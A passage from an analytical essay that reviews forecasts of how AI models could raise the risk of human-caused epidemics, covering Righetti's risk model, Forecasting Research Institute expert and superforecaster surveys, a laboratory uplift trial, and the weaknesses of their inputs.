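He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about 20%, and the average death toll at 2.5 million. The annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic is then 0.15% without the AI system and about 1% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, and he values the increase at about $100 billion a year. Even with the AI system, about 99 years out of 100 would have no deaths from such an epidemic.

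The 2,000 estimate is the median of many simulations with varying inputs. Multiplying the central figures, 0.15% and 2.5 million, gives nearly 3,800. When a few simulated outcomes are enormous, the average is higher than the median, so 2,000 is probably too low for expected deaths.

Righetti estimates the risk at 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI and 0.15% to 13% a year with it. The ranges overlap a good deal, and the 1.4% at the top of the first is higher than Righetti's best guess for a world with a dangerous model.

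Six specialists and five *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own figures. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year to 0.6%, and their median expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti reasonably takes this as broad agreement, but the reviewers had all read a draft containing his reasoning and estimates, so their answers partly reflect his. Even so, some of their ranges didn't overlap with each other.

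He also tried a scenario in which AI helps people find a new virus comparable to COVID-19, which would take beyond-expert assistance. The annual chance of an epidemic rises further, from about 1% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because he assumes each epidemic kills four times as many people. On his figures, expert-level help is enough to add thousands of expected deaths a year, but most of the deaths in the worst scenario depend on finding such a virus, which specialists can't yet do.

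### Whose skill the risk depends on

In Righetti's baseline without AI, about 70% of the likely attacks come from the 150,000 biologists with doctorates, which complicates the case for worrying mainly about novices. These biologists are few, but he thinks each is far more likely to succeed than someone with an ordinary science degree, and ten times as likely to try.

Righetti's central figures can be used to estimate how much the gain in the Active Site trial would add to the risk. If novices became 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise by only about a tenth, from roughly 0.16% to 0.18%. If the biologists gained as much as the novices, it would rise to about 0.22%. The trial's models were also much less capable than those in Righetti's scenario.

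### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that chance.

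| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No further assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts thought the safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, or 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points. Developers would have to keep the weights of the best models private and protect the models against people who try to get round their restrictions, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. The estimate is encouraging, but governments mostly haven't put these safeguards in place yet. Capable open-weight models are already available, and the new American screening rules cover only federally funded buyers.

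The figures in the middle rows seem inconsistent. A world in which half of all non-experts can make a virus should be much more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a test, yet the experts rated the test result as slightly more dangerous. They may have thought that a model that could beat the virologists would also help in many other ways. Another possible explanation is that people asked for very small probabilities settle on "somewhat over 1%" for anything that sounds alarming.

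Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was by then 1.5%, not 0.3%.

The institute's next survey didn't support that prediction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the Active Site trial and the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. They defined a major outbreak slightly differently, as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and included laboratory accidents. The median estimate was still 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The two surveys questioned different groups, so the forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent, but a test result that was supposed to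 increase the risk fivefold had no visible effect on the next estimate.

The results of the laboratory trial changed people's estimates only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing them, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. Virologists had predicted the trial worst. Their median forecast was that 30% of people without an AI model and 40% of people with one would finish, but only about 6% of all participants did. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. This evidence comes from one trial and small groups, but it is a reason not to rely on virologists alone for the laboratory numbers in a risk model.

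Parry and colleagues also asked people how they would estimate the risk if a future trial found a big effect. The median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a quarter of the model group finished and only 5% of the internet group did, and to 1.3% if half of the model group finished. So a fivefold gain in skill slightly more than doubles the estimated risk, and a tenfold gain roughly quadruples it. We would expect about this pattern if a third of the present risk depended on what novices can do in a laboratory and the rest came from accidents, states and trained people. By the same reasoning, a 1.4-fold gain would raise the risk by about an eighth, close to the tenth that Righetti's figures give.

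### How far to trust the estimates

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments would be, because the two projects share people, experts and some assumptions. Righetti co-wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the 2025 survey, and used the survey's answers as one source for his own inputs. Williams also helped to write the follow-up.

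Many of the inputs are educated guesses. Righetti estimated how long a would-be attacker would keep going from terrorist plots and the survey, then compared the answers with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership, which he says are only a rough check. The experts split into two camps on whether a known virus would cause an epidemic if released. He put the chance that such a design exists at 40%, so his 20% chance of an epidemic is a compromise between the two camps, and few of the experts held a view in between.

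The number of people who would try is even harder to estimate. Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with other rare crimes, including plots to assassinate American presidents, which he puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million people a year. These may be the 32 plots since the Second World War that he mentions elsewhere. If so, the rate would be about 0.002 per million people a year, because the American population has lived more than 15 billion person-years since then. He may have counted a narrower group of people. Either way, the choice of whom to count can change the answer by a factor of about forty, and whether assassins are a sensible comparison is a separate question.

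Public records also miss attempts. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it, over thirty times as many. Most of them presumably gave up or lacked the skill. A risk model that takes the number of attempts from one of these sources and the success rate from the other will be wrong by the same factor.

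His central rates imply that two or three people a year worldwide would spend at least a month trying to make a virus as a weapon. Nearly all of them would have almost no chance of success. Nobody has the data for a better calculation, and the other half of the formula is also in doubt. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline for AI uplift.

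The estimates are still useful for showing which inputs matter. Their uncertainty also grows in a sensible order, with the reviewers' range covering about a factor of ten for the number of people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. The estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is much less informative without its range, because the true figure could be a twentieth of that or twenty times as much.

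### Would easier access create attempts?

Righetti assumes that the AI system in his scenario doubles the share of people outside the expert group who try, since more would try if they knew it might work. If that share stayed the same, his central figures would give an annual risk of about 0.7% instead of about 1.1%, so nearly half of the added risk comes from people whom the AI system encouraged to try.

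The two effects multiply. If a tenth of people with science degrees could make a virus but no more of them tried to, he finds fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If their ability stayed the same but one in a million of them tried each year, up from 0.03 in a million, there would be fewer than 33,000. With both changes, there would be more than 100,000.

His reasoning about effort is persuasive. Someone who expects a project to take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20% chance. But the evidence from terrorists is mixed. Attacks come in waves, and some studies suggest that publicity about mass shootings leads to more of them. Yet COVID-19 showed how much harm a pandemic can do, and it doesn't seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

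AI could also increase the number of serious attempts by shortening the work, even if no one's intentions changed. Righetti estimates that the number of people who persist halves each time the effort required doubles. Of those who would put in a month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. If AI cut a year's work to three months, four times as many people would see it through. He thinks a model would make a large difference only if it helped people who give up after three to six months, because the few who persist for a year or more already account for most of the successes he expects among novices.

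A few people can already attempt many cyberattacks. A biological attack takes months and may kill the attacker, so the same people can't make as many attempts.

Police and intelligence services have better information about intent because they know about plots that they stopped or that the plotters abandoned, but researchers can't see most of it. Even this information is incomplete, since American state and local police don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes that they prevent, according to the FBI.
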